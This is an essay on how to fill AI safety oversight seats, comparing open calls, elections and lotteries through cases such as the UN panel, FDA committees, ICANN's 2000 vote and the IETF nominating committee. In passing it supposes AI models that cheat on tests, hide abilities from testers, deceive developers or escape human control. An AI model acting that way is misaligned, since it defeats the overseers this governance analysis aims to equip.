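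Having more than one route to nomination helped in 2025, when the Trump administration withdrew from the IPCC's work and a group of American universities with observer status nominated US scientists instead. If only governments could nominate, these scientists would have needed another country to propose them. It is hard to tell whether the wider selection has improved the reports, because the IPCC changed other things over the same years and nobody can rerun an assessment with different authors. The argument for it is mainly about coverage. A chapter on African droughts benefits from authors who know the local data, and governments are more likely to accept findings that their own scientists helped to write.

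Outside committees advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether drugs are safe and effective. The FDA publishes requests for nominations, and anyone may nominate themselves or someone else, but the agency chooses the members. Consumer groups can put forward representatives, and patients have also taken part since the early 1990s, after pressure from AIDS activists. An agency that simply invited eminent doctors would have overlooked these patients, who know which side effects a patient would accept for a chance of living longer.

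The open call has done less for the scientific seats. The FDA was already advertising seats when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the agency's recruitment in 2008. Outside experts still suggested that the FDA look harder among retired professionals, university staff and statisticians. People who don't read the official journals where notices appear have to hear about a seat from someone else.

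Good selection has sometimes produced frank, independent advice, but the FDA doesn't have to follow it. In November 2020, none of the 11 voting members of one advisory committee accepted that the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was good evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it the following June, and three members resigned.

In 2025 the FDA's commissioner began inviting experts to sit on panels. After one panel discussed antidepressants in pregnancy, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists complained that it was badly unbalanced. The experts may have been right on some points, but by inviting them instead of openly calling for nominations, the agency gave up its best defense against the charge that it had picked them for their opinions.

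Meta, then called Facebook, set up a website where anyone could recommend candidates for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The company chose four co-chairs, who worked with it to choose the other members. The first 20 members, announced in May 2020, included a former Danish prime minister, a Nobel Peace Prize winner and a former editor of *The Guardian*, all prominent enough for the company to have found them without a public call.

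The board has since overruled Meta in most of the cases it has decided, so Meta's role in choosing the members didn't make them obedient. But that role lost the board some trust at the start. Within five months, a group of Meta's critics had set up a rival called the Real Facebook Oversight Board.

### Google's nine-day council

A year earlier, Google had chosen a council by invitation alone. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of AI. They included academics, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

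More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. One of the academics, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said it was going "back to the drawing board".

An open call would not have settled the argument about James. Someone could have nominated her, and Google could have defended her as a representative of views that many Americans hold. But Google had published no criteria to explain any of its eight choices, and it learned how strong the objections were only after it had committed itself. The members also had no power over Google's products, which gave them little reason to stay through the dispute. Meta's board, by contrast, had a charter, independent funding and the power to make binding decisions on individual posts. These probably did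 more than the recommendations website to help it survive.

### Who makes the final cut

An open call widens the longlist, but in most of these cases a small group still decided which names to take from it.

| Body | Who may put names forward | Who picks from them |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Anyone except UN staff | Reviewers from three UN bodies and the secretary-general; the Assembly votes on the whole list |
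| EU scientific panel | Anyone who meets the criteria | The European Commission |
| International AI Safety Report's advisers | Invited countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Each nominating body |
| IPCC authors | Governments and observer organisations | Elected bureaus |
| FDA committees | Anyone | The FDA |
| Meta's Oversight Board at its founding | Anyone | Meta and the four co-chairs it chose |

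The UN's total of 2,600 applicants doesn't show whether reviewers gave every application the same attention, were more likely to choose people they had already heard of, or settled all 40 names in advance. Suppose that they had already heard of 100 applicants, each of whom had a 20% chance of selection, while each of the other 2,500 had a 0.8% chance. On average, the familiar applicants would take 20 of the 40 seats, despite being less than 4% of the pool. The reviewers needn't have done anything improper, because people often become well known by doing good work. The call would still have achieved a lot, since the other 20 members would have had no chance if the UN had only invited people it already knew of.

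A call may be a sham if the deadline is only a week or two away, the criteria fit one person's career suspiciously well, or the organisation already treats someone as the next holder of the post. After the result, the most telling sign is that everyone chosen had been asked to apply. An organisation that won't say how many people applied or who judged them may have run a fair call, but outsiders have no reason to believe it did. The UN passes most of these tests. It published its criteria, allowed five weeks and reported the number of applicants, but it kept its reviewers anonymous.

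An organisation could easily name its reviewers and publish how many applicants reached each stage and how many of those chosen had been personally invited to apply. At least one reviewer should come from outside the organisation, as in the British competitions for public posts. If the last round leaves more good candidates than seats, the reviewers could draw lots among them.

The US National Academies, which assemble expert committees to advise the federal government, publish the names and biographies of provisional members and give the public 20 days to comment. With a similar comment period, Google might have learned about its employees' objections in time to explain or change its choices, and the UN could have examined Ukraine's complaint about a single candidate before asking the Assembly to vote on all 40. But a comment period exposes candidates to public attacks, and some good candidates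 would refuse to go through it. It therefore suits a panel that will publish its advice under its members' names better than a post that depends on confidential work.

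## Elected seats: evidence from companies, pension funds and safety committees

An election gives the final choice to a much larger group than an open call does, since a few officials usually decide after an open call. No leading American AI company lets its staff, its users or the public elect a director outright, though Anthropic's employees can settle a dispute over one seat. So most of the evidence on elected seats comes from other fields.

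### Who gets a vote

The appointing authority has to decide who may vote before anyone writes the election rules. For a safety seat, the voters could be the company's staff, its users, AI researchers in general or the public. The choice matters because candidates will offer what the voters want, and voters can only reward qualities they can recognise.

Staff know the most about what happens inside the company. The engineers who trained a model may know that it cheated on a test, or that managers rushed a safety review, weeks before any director does. Staff can also tell which candidates understand the work. But they want their employer to succeed, and many own its shares.

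Users know how a product behaves from day to day and would notice if it started giving bad medical advice, but few could tell whether the model hides its abilities from testers. A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, and the company holds the only list of them, so it would have a lot of control over who heard about the vote.

AI researchers at universities, nonprofits and other companies could judge a candidate's competence well, but overseers elected by their own profession may go easy on its members. Until 2009, British doctors elected members of the General Medical Council, which can ban doctors from practising. A public inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, criticised the council in 2004 for being too protective of doctors, and the government later replaced the elections with appointments.

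The public has the best claim to a vote, because everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe, but it also knows the least about the candidates. Most voters would have to rely on a party's endorsement or a famous name, and a good alignment researcher may have neither.

### Worker directors in Germany

German companies have had staff-elected directors for decades. A large German company has an executive board, which runs it, and a supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the executives. In many companies, the workers elect a third of the supervisory board. In the largest, they elect half, but the shareholders choose the chair, who breaks ties.

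Companies with worker directors tend to be older and bigger than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing similar German stock corporations formed just before and just after a change in the law. In August 1994, Germany stopped requiring worker directors at newly formed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but slightly older ones had to keep theirs.

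Jäger and colleagues compared companies on either side of the cut-off. They then checked the result against limited liability companies formed in the same periods, whose rules had not changed. If the older stock corporations had paid more just because they were older, the older limited liability companies should have paid more too. The wage data came from social security records for the whole of Germany, according to NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*.

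Worker directors had no effect on wages, even at companies with a lot of freedom to set pay, and labour's share of income didn't change either. Companies with worker directors had 40 to 50% more long-term capital, such as buildings and machinery. Many economists would have predicted less capital, because investors might hesitate to pay for a factory if workers could demand more of the profits once it was built.

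This is good evidence against the fear that staff directors would enrich staff at the company's expense or scare off investment. It is weaker evidence about what they would do with real control, since they held only a third of the seats and the shareholders' side could always outvote them. The research also didn't measure accidents or dangerous products. The extra capital isn't clearly good for AI safety, because an AI company's long-term capital is largely data centres, and building more of them may lead it to reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

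### Trustees of American pension funds

American public pension funds put elected and appointed people on the same boards. Some trustees have seats because they hold a state office, such as treasurer. State officials appoint others, and the fund's members, such as teachers and police officers, elect the rest. *Political Representation and Governance* (Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh, 2018) compared how well different boards had invested in private equity, which mostly means stakes in companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the study used thousands of investments that 212 funds made between 1990 and 2011.

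*Pension Fund Board Composition and Investment Performance* (2016), an early version of research by Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh, found that pension funds had the poorest returns when their boards had many state officials or officials' appointees. Funds with many elected board members had the next poorest.

The reasons Andonov and colleagues found for the two results matter more for safety seats than the ranking does. The state officials were relatively well educated and experienced in finance, and the researchers linked their poor results partly to investments that made political sense and partly to political donations from the finance industry. The elected trustees did badly because they had less financial experience. An appointing authority can address inexperience by setting a minimum qualification or paying for training, but it is much harder to stop an expert from favouring their donors.

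These results are correlations, and states that put politicians on pension boards may differ in other ways. Reverse causation, where poor returns lead states to add politicians, is less likely than usual. Andonov and colleagues noted that many of the laws fixing who sits on the boards were decades old, so those laws were passed before the returns in question.

The people who elect pension trustees also want the fund to deliver what it should, because it holds their own retirement money, but an AI company's staff are only a tiny fraction of the people its models could harm.

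### Safety representatives and Piper Alpha

The work of safety representatives is closer to that of an AI safety seat. British trade unions have been able to appoint them since 1978 in workplaces where the employer recognises the union. The representatives inspect the workplace, investigate accidents and take complaints to management. Since 1996, employers have also had to consult workers who have no union representative, either directly or through people those workers elect.

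The economists Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl used a 1990 survey to compare injury rates at British manufacturing plants. Plants with a joint safety committee where unions appointed all the worker members had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than plants where management decided alone. The committees may not account for all of this large difference, because managers who accept a strong committee may already care more about safety.

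Injury counts also depend on people reporting their injuries. Using a 1998 survey, Paul Fenn and Simon Ashby found that workplaces with more union members reported more injuries and illnesses. Unions may be stronger where work is dangerous, but a representative who persuades people to stop hiding their injuries will also raise the number reported while making the workplace safer.

In 1989, a year after the Piper Alpha disaster, new regulations let offshore workers elect safety representatives by secret ballot, whether or not they belonged to a union. Explosions and fire had destroyed the North Sea oil platform on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people, after the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve.

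No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since, but we can't tell how much the elections contributed. Within five years of the fire, the government had also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and required operators to produce a detailed written case that each installation was safe. Disasters like Piper Alpha are also so rare that decades without one would be fairly likely even if the representatives achieved little.

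AI companies would have the same difficulty judging a staff-elected safety director. They could instead count the problems the director raised and record how management responded to each.

Many offshore workers were employed by contractors, who could get rid of a troublesome representative by not asking them back for the next trip. In 1992 Parliament passed a law to protect representatives from such retaliation. A staff-elected director at an AI company would need similar protection, because otherwise the chief executive they oversee could fire them from their day job.

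### ICANN's worldwide vote

In October 2000 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) let internet users anywhere in the world elect five of its 19 directors, one for each region. ICANN coordinates the internet's naming system, which lets a computer find the right website when someone types an address.

By the end of July, more than 158,000 people had registered, according to ICANN (2000). They then had to activate their membership with a code that arrived by post, and only about half did. The Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* describes how ICANN's server became so hard to reach late in the registration period that an unknown number of people couldn't sign up. The voting system also broke down twice.

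In the end, 34,035 people voted. ICANN put turnout at close to 45% of members and quoted its election contractor as usually seeing 13 to 18% in elections of this type, but Stellin (2000) reported low turnout as one of the election's problems. ICANN's figure leaves out people who registered but never activated their membership. Including them, turnout was about 22%.

| Region | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
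| Asia and the Pacific | 17,745 | Masanobu Katoh, Japan |
| Europe | 11,309 | Andy Müller-Maguhn, Germany |
| North America | 3,449 | Karl Auerbach, United States |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1,402 | Ivan Moura Campos, Brazil |
| Africa | 130 | Nii Quaynor, Ghana |

Each region elected one director, so a vote in Africa counted for as much as 136 votes in Asia. A few dozen people voting together could have changed the African result.

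Organised groups mattered in the larger regions as well. *ICANN at-large members sorted by country, as of May 22* (beeline, 2000) relays a mailing-list message saying that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran something like a voter-registration campaign. Caslon Analytics reports suspicions that businesses had mobilised voters from the top down in the Asia-Pacific region, and similar suggestions about Germany. The European winner was a German from a well-known hackers' club, and the Asian winner worked for the Japanese technology company Fujitsu. When people choose whether to join the electorate, whoever is best at recruiting them has a large advantage. Signing up voters is a normal part of an election, though, and neither result proves that anyone cheated.

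ICANN never held another such election. Its president, Stuart Lynn, argued in February 2002 that a self-selected pool of unknown voters was a fatally flawed way to choose directors, and later that year ICANN had a nominating committee fill the seats instead. Lynn was right to question the voter pool, since 34,000 people could hardly represent every internet user. However, ICANN could have fixed much of what went wrong with a better server and a simpler registration system. NAIS (2001), a project by ten research teams from around the world, had studied the election in each region to learn how to give the public a voice. The Markle Foundation wrote that year that ICANN had cast doubt on its commitment to public participation.

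The election also produced at least one director whom management could not control. Auerbach, a critic of ICANN, sued it for access to its corporate records and won in 2002. A nominating committee would probably not have chosen him. The board may have had good reasons for abandoning elections, but doing so also ended the process that had given him a seat.

### What voters care about most

In most American states, regulators control what electricity companies can charge. Voters elect these regulators in some states, while governors or legislators appoint them in others. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explained why the method of selection might affect prices. People choose a governor mainly on matters such as taxes and schools, so a governor can appoint someone friendly to the electricity companies and lose few votes. But someone who runs for regulator has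 to talk about electricity bills.

They tested the idea on 40 states that kept the same system from 1960 to 1997. According to a summary by Besley, households in states that elected their regulators paid about $60 less a year, at 1992 prices. He also cites earlier research that found lower telephone rates in states with elected regulators. Because none of the 40 states switched systems, the study could only compare states with each other, and the price gap could reflect some difference that the adjustments for costs and population missed.

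Saving sixty dollars a year helps households, but lower prices may also reduce investment, because an electricity company has less reason to invest in its network when its profits are lower. Voters see their monthly bill but not the ageing transformer that the company put off replacing, so an elected regulator who lets prices rise to pay for maintenance could easily lose to one who promises to cut them.

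An elected AI safety seat would have the same weakness if voters cared mainly about something other than the risks the seat exists to limit. Candidates would learn to campaign on whatever voters noticed most. The danger of a model deceiving its developers might never come up, even if the winner represented voters well on everything else.

### Staff-elected seats at AI companies

Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, proposes in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025) that AI companies have two governing chambers, one for shareholders and one for workers. The chambers would choose the top managers together, and each could veto major decisions. She argues that outside regulators learn about new dangers too late because the technology keeps changing, while the people building it learn about them much earlier.

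Her proposal would give workers much more power than German law does. A veto meant to improve safety should apply to releasing a model but not to delaying its release. If a release needs both chambers' consent, workers can stop a dangerous one, but if a delay also needs it, they can block the delay.

The idea has started to interest politicians. Democratic Intelligence's *AI* (2026) lists Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister, as a speaker at a conference at the Palace of Westminster on 20 November 2026 about worker voice in AI labs.

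In early 2025, a venture capitalist made a more modest suggestion in Brookings' *Researchers United*: staff could press their company to let them elect one board representative. He argued that staff often spot risks before their leaders do and have less incentive to maximise the share price. But he also wrote that standout researchers receive packages of $5 million or more a year and that the line between worker and owner is blurred at AI labs.

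Employees' shares are a serious problem because they can give employees a financial reason to oppose a delay that would make a model safer. Suppose an employee owns $4 million of stock, and delaying a model by six months would cut its value by 5%. The delay would cost her $200,000. An accident that destroyed the company would cost her all $4 million, so her shares also give her a reason to be careful. But if she thought only about money, she would support the delay only if it cut the chance of such an accident by at least 5 percentage points. If it removed a 4% chance, which most other people would find appalling for a disaster that large, she would still be better off financially if the company released the model without the delay.

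Money isn't the only thing that affects how people vote. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter in 2026 opposing the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. In other cases, money may have mattered more. When the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, tried to break away in 2017, Google gave them and their staff higher pay and more stock, and they stayed. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly backed Altman against the board in 2023, though loyalty and fear for the company could explain that just as well as money.

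DeepMind's British staff voted in May 2026 to unionise. They want Google to set up an independent ethics body and to let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Google had promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but the board met only once. On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that about 1,200 London employees would soon vote on whether the union should negotiate for them.

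Neither account mentions a demand for an elected board seat, but the campaign gives some idea of how one might work. The organisers' main concern is the military and surveillance use of their technology. If the same staff elected a director, they might well choose an expert on that subject who knew little about how a model could escape human control. Military use is a legitimate concern, but a company that wants its elected director to cover loss of control as well would have to write this into the qualifications.

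Lovely argues that AI workers will lose their bargaining power once AI can do AI research, because companies will no longer need them. If the company's charter gave workers the right to elect a director, that right would outlast their bargaining power. But the electorate might shrink to a few hundred people whom management had chosen to keep, and they would be much less independent as a group.

One staff-elected director on a board of seven would be a reasonable experiment. That director could tell the others what worried the engineers. OpenAI's directors badly needed that information when they doubted what their chief executive was telling them. A staff-elected majority would be harder to justify, because it would give control to people with millions of dollars at stake in the next release.

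### Public control without a public vote

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the public own half of the largest American AI companies. Under his bill, a company would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock once its AI sales reached $200 million a year. The stock would go into a fund worth almost $7 trillion by his estimate (Associated Press, 2026). Seven commissioners would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for equal representation on each company's board.

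The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, without a public election. This would make them only weakly accountable to voters, although Sanders said it would make their decisions "accountable to the public". As with appointed electricity regulators, voters could punish a poor choice only by voting against a president whom they were also judging on other issues. The pension evidence gives reason for caution about officials in particular, since they did worse than elected trustees despite having better financial backgrounds.

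The fund would also pay every American more than $1,000 a year, by Sanders's estimate. Everyone would then have a smaller version of AI company employees' problem, because slowing the companies down could shrink their payments. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier shares Sanders's fear of concentrated power but rejects his remedy. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

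Electing the commissioners directly would make them more accountable, but voters would again focus on the issues they notice most. In a 2025 poll cited by the Associated Press, about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Data centres have also drawn local protests over electricity and water. Candidates would probably campaign on jobs and bills. When Sanders explained what his commissioners might do, he mentioned stopping decisions that could cause widespread job losses. A national election might produce a good commissioner for the economic effects of AI, but it is a poor way to find someone who can question a technical safety report.

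### Running an election with qualification rules

An AI company that wanted one staff-elected safety director could proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the electorate before announcing the election.** Include everyone who has worked there for at least six months, contractors too. Nobody can then hire or sign up supporters once the campaign starts.
2. **Let outsiders stand.** Anyone with the signatures of 25 voters can be a candidate, so staff can nominate a professor or a former regulator who owns no shares in the company.
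3. **Have an independent panel check qualifications.** It might give each candidate a real safety report with the names removed and ask what is missing from it. Everyone who meets the published standard goes on the ballot. The panel gives written reasons for each rejection and doesn't rank the rest, because otherwise it would be making the choice itself.
4. **Publish each candidate's ties and shareholdings.** The winner sells any shares at once, or fixes their value on the day of the election, as Ian Hogarth did with his Anthropic shares when he became chair of Britain's taskforce.
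5. **Hold a secret, ranked ballot through an outside firm.** Voters put the candidates in order. If nobody has a majority, the firm eliminates the last-placed candidate and passes those votes to each voter's next choice, until someone has more than half. ICANN counted its votes this way, and it prevents two similar candidates from splitting their support. The firm should test the system under heavy load first.
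6. **Give the winner one fixed term of about four years and protect their job.** Management can't dismiss or demote a staff member for what they do as a director. Without a second term to win, the director has less reason to please colleagues who want a quick release.
7. **Report back to the voters.** Much of the director's work will be confidential, so staff can't judge it directly. The company can still publish how many concerns the director raised, how many led to a change and how many are unresolved.

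## Selection by lot: juries, technical committees and citizens' assemblies

Nobody can campaign for a seat filled by lottery, so selection by lot avoids the registration drives that may have helped decide ICANN's election. But a lottery could give a safety seat to someone who can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

How serious this is depends on what the lot decides. Courts use lots to choose jurors, who make the decisions themselves. The organisation that sets many of the internet's technical standards draws lots for a committee, which then spends months choosing the organisation's leaders. The University of Basel once used a lot only at the end, to pick a professor from three candidates it had already judged fit for the post.

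Jurors need no expertise. The jury that heard *Musk v. Altman* in Oakland began as a random draw from local residents, and the court could then remove people who might be biased. Both sides called witnesses and challenged each other's evidence. Juries seem to handle contested evidence well, even on difficult subjects. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 criminal cases tried by juries in their courts. The judges agreed with the jury in 78% of cases, and disagreed no more often when the evidence was hard to follow. Judges can be wrong too, but if jurors had often misunderstood difficult evidence, the judges should have disagreed with them more often in those cases.

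Jurors hear from two sides, each looking for flaws in the other's case, but a safety committee deciding whether to delay a model's release hears mostly from the company that built it. Committee members therefore have a harder job than jurors in one respect, because they have to notice for themselves what the company left out.

### The internet's nominating committee

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that let computers exchange data, including those for email and web traffic. Many of the people who understand these standards work for companies that sell network equipment, and those companies can make a lot of money from a standard that suits their products. AI safety has much the same conflict of interest.

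Every year a nominating committee reviews about half the seats on the IETF's two main leadership bodies. These are the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards, and the Internet Architecture Board, which looks after the internet's overall design. The current committee has 14 seats to fill, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027* (2026): seven on the steering group, six on the architecture board and one on a trust. The previous committee also chose the IETF's chair.

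The ten voting members of the committee are volunteers drawn by lot. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (RFC 8713, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood) sets the rules and bars anyone who sits on the leadership bodies from volunteering. A chair runs the committee and the leadership bodies send liaisons, but none of them can vote on candidates. The committee gets a description of the expertise each job needs, collects nominations, interviews people, and chooses either the current holder or somebody better.

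The lottery never puts anyone directly in charge of the internet's standards, because the committee chooses the leaders and another body confirms or rejects each choice. The architecture board reviews choices for the steering group, and the board of the Internet Society, a related nonprofit, reviews choices for the architecture board. After a rejection, the committee has to choose again.

Only people with recent IETF experience can volunteer. *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) sets out three ways to qualify. A volunteer must have attended three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online, been chair or secretary of a working group in the past three years, or written at least two IETF documents in the past five years.

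### The draw, step by step

The committee's first members came from slips of paper. A member of the clergy picked the names in each of the first three years, and the chair's spouse did it in the fourth, according to Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*. However honest these people were, anyone who wasn't in the room had to take the result on trust. The IETF now uses a calculation that anyone can repeat at home. In July 2026 it went like this:

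1. The chair published a numbered list of 168 volunteers.
2. The chair named four public lotteries, in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia, whose results would supply the randomness.
3. After the lotteries, the chair sorted each one's numbers from lowest to highest and joined them into one long string, beginning 10.15.21.22.26.37.40.
4. A program added a counter to both ends of the string and put it through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
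5. The program divided this number by 168 and added one to the remainder. The remainder was 20, so the first seat went to the 21st person on the list, Luis Contreras of the telecoms company Telefónica.
6. The program crossed him off, raised the counter by one and repeated the calculation with 167 names, then 166, and so on.

The community then has at least a week to challenge the result. IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) gives the lottery numbers and every intermediate result, so a volunteer can check the chair's work with just the numbered list and a short program.

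One lottery would not be enough. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten people from 100, but an American Powerball draw has only about 292 million possible results, so most of the possible committees could never come up. Eastlake recommends using only three or four sources, because each extra one could be late or cancelled. He also advises against stock prices. If a company merges or splits its shares on the chosen day, the chair has to decide which figure to use, and the method is meant to remove that kind of discretion.

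### What the employer cap does

No more than two of the ten members may have the same main employer. To see why this matters, suppose that 100 people volunteer, 30 of them from one company, and there is no cap. The chance that exactly *k* of the ten members come from that company is

C(30, *k*) × C(70, 10 − *k*) / C(100, 10)

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* people from *n*.

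| Members from the company | Chance without a cap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 11.3% |
| 2 | 23.7% |
| 3 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 20.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% |
| 6 or more | 3.9% |

Without the cap, the company would get three or more seats about 63% of the time. The cap cuts this to zero. The last row shows that the lottery alone makes a majority unlikely, so the cap mainly stops a company from getting a large minority.

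The cap changed the outcome in 2026, when four of the first ten people drawn were from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The chair kept the first two and skipped the other two, as well as the next person drawn, who was also from Huawei. The last two seats went to people from Nokia and the security company Zscaler. Huawei needn't have done anything wrong, since many of its engineers take part. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 volunteers, of whom 30 gave a Huawei company as their affiliation and 20 gave Cisco. Without a cap, Huawei's chance of getting three or more seats that year would have been about 19%.

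An employer cap requires someone to decide what counts as the same employer. Three more of the 2025 volunteers were from Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm. A consultant who earns most of their income from one company can also list themselves as independent. The IETF has no precise definition and trusts people to be honest. AI safety would need a stricter rule, because researchers at several nonprofits may all depend on the same funder, and an employer cap would treat them as unconnected.

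Taking over the committee would still require a lot of people. Duke calculated that with 300 genuine volunteers and no cap, an attacker would need 365 volunteers of its own for an even chance of winning six seats. With the cap, at least three organisations would have to conspire, with 257 volunteers each. But someone can now qualify by attending three meetings online over about eight months, possibly for free, and Duke warns that one person could do this under several names. The community might not notice five strangers among the volunteers, though it would probably notice hundreds.

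### Problems with the draw, and proposed reforms

The draw can be trusted only if the list of names is reliable. In 2006 the chair published the list late, and it included a sitting member of the Internet Architecture Board, who wasn't eligible. The draw didn't select that person, but the chair decided to rerun it, according to his notice, quoted in *Re: NomCom 2006/07: Selection Process Reset* (2006).

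A participant explained in *RE: Adjusting the Nomcom process* (2006) that neither mistake was fatal by itself, but together they let people suspect that someone had added the name after the random numbers were known. Adding a name changes the number that the program divides by, which can change every pick. About 20 people were ineligible, so there were more than a million combinations of them that could be added to the list. A dishonest chair could have tried different combinations until the program picked the chair's friends.

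The remedy is to freeze the list before the lotteries. If there is a dispute about someone, Eastlake recommends leaving the name in and skipping it if it is drawn, which affects one seat instead of all ten. In 2025 the chair first chose lotteries that were too early, then chose later dates after members objected, so that all the numbers would be drawn after the deadline for disputes (IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025)).

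Because the full order of names becomes public, someone who wins a seat can see who is next and give that person the seat by declining it. In *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, a draft update of his own method, Eastlake (2024) suggests preventing this with a fresh draw for declined seats, using a secret number that the chair fixes before the first draw. Not everyone at the IETF considers this a problem, and the 2026 committee still used the older method.

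The objection about competence has come up inside the IETF too. In *Nomcom Enhancements*, Crocker, Brim and colleagues (2010) pointed out that a person could volunteer after attending a few meetings, without ever having written a standard or led a group. They argued that the draw would eventually produce a committee with no experienced members, which would depend too heavily on liaisons from the leadership it was meant to judge.

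In the table above, the chance of drawing no experienced members is 2.3% if 30 of the 100 volunteers are experienced, and 9.5%, or about one year in ten, if only 20 are. Crocker and colleagues wanted to draw three of the ten members from a separate pool of people who had led a working group or served on a leadership body. Anyone not picked would go into the general draw. The proposal expired without becoming a rule, but it is a simple fix, and an AI version of the committee should probably include it. Three people who had tested advanced models could explain to the other seven why one candidate's answer was better than another's.

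Knodel (2026), in *Composition and Comportment of the IETF Nominating Committee*, proposes changes to how members behave after they are drawn by lot. They would tell the chair about any financial or personal relationship with a candidate and recuse themselves from discussing that person. This matters because the lottery removes favouritism only from the choice of the committee, and ten randomly chosen engineers can still prefer their friends. The chair would set common questions for everyone applying for the same job. Knodel would also prevent all ten members from being of the same gender.

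### Choosing a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen partly by lot, who study a public question and make recommendations. Most people ignore the invitation. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the House of Commons set up in 2019, wrote to 30,000 households. About 1,700 people volunteered for the 110 places, a response rate of roughly 6%, which is fairly high for an assembly.

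Volunteers tend to be better educated and more interested in the subject than people who ignore the invitation, so a simple draw among volunteers would produce an unrepresentative assembly. Organisers therefore set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. Climate Assembly UK also had a quota for how worried people were about climate change, so that environmentalists wouldn't be overrepresented.

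Quotas make the lottery less equal. Suppose an assembly needs five graduates and five non-graduates, and 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer. Each graduate has a 6.25% chance of a seat, and each non-graduate has a 25% chance. No method can avoid this, but when several quotas overlap, a poorly designed method can make the chances far more unequal than the quotas require.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, developed a way to make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. Their program looks for many panels that meet every quota and gives each one a probability. It sets the probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then raises the next lowest, and so on. It then draws one panel using these probabilities.

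Suppose an assembly of two must have one man and one woman, and one young person and one old person. The volunteers are one young man, one old woman, three old men and three young women. Ten pairs meet the quotas: the young man with the old woman, or any of the three old men with any of the three young women. If the organisers picked one of these pairs at random, the young man and the old woman would each have a 10% chance of selection and everyone else would have 30%. The method of Flanigan and colleagues would give the first pair a probability of 25% and split the other 75% evenly among the remaining nine, so all eight volunteers would have a 25% chance.

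"Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies" (2021) introduced a method that makes volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible while still meeting demographic quotas. Using data from ten assemblies, the paper showed that an older method had left some volunteers with almost no chance of a seat. More than 40 assemblies had already used the new method when the paper came out. But the method can't correct for differences that nobody measures. An assembly on AI could match the country perfectly on age and education and still contain too many people who enjoy arguing about technology.

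### South Korea's two reactors

In 2017 a panel chosen partly by lot settled whether South Korea would finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on a promise to scrap them, but they were more than a quarter finished when he took office. His government stopped construction for three months and said it would respect the panel's conclusion.

The organisers surveyed 20,006 people by phone, and 5,981 said they were willing to take part. The organisers drew 500 of these volunteers to match the public in age, sex and opinion about the reactors. In the survey, 36.6% wanted to finish building the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop, and the rest were undecided. The panel members studied written and online material from both sides, then met for three days in October to question experts. Of the 500, 471 stayed to the end.

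In the final vote, 59.5% of the panel voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to stop. The 19-point gap was far larger than chance in the draw could explain. A 53% majority also favoured reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power in the long run. Moon accepted both conclusions, and construction resumed. This is strong evidence that a body chosen by lot can be independent of the government that set it up.

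The case is also encouraging about the members' competence. Their scores on a factual quiz roughly doubled during the process, and many undecided members made up their minds. However, they were weighing cost, jobs, safety and energy supply against each other, which is largely a question of values. They didn't inspect the reactors' designs, and the nuclear regulator still had to license the plant. The equivalent in AI would be to ask a panel how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research, while specialists estimate its size.

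The panel also depended on its briefings, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power fought over their contents. In Korea, both sides had well-informed people who could correct each other. When only an AI company has tested a model, nobody outside the company can correct a briefing about it.

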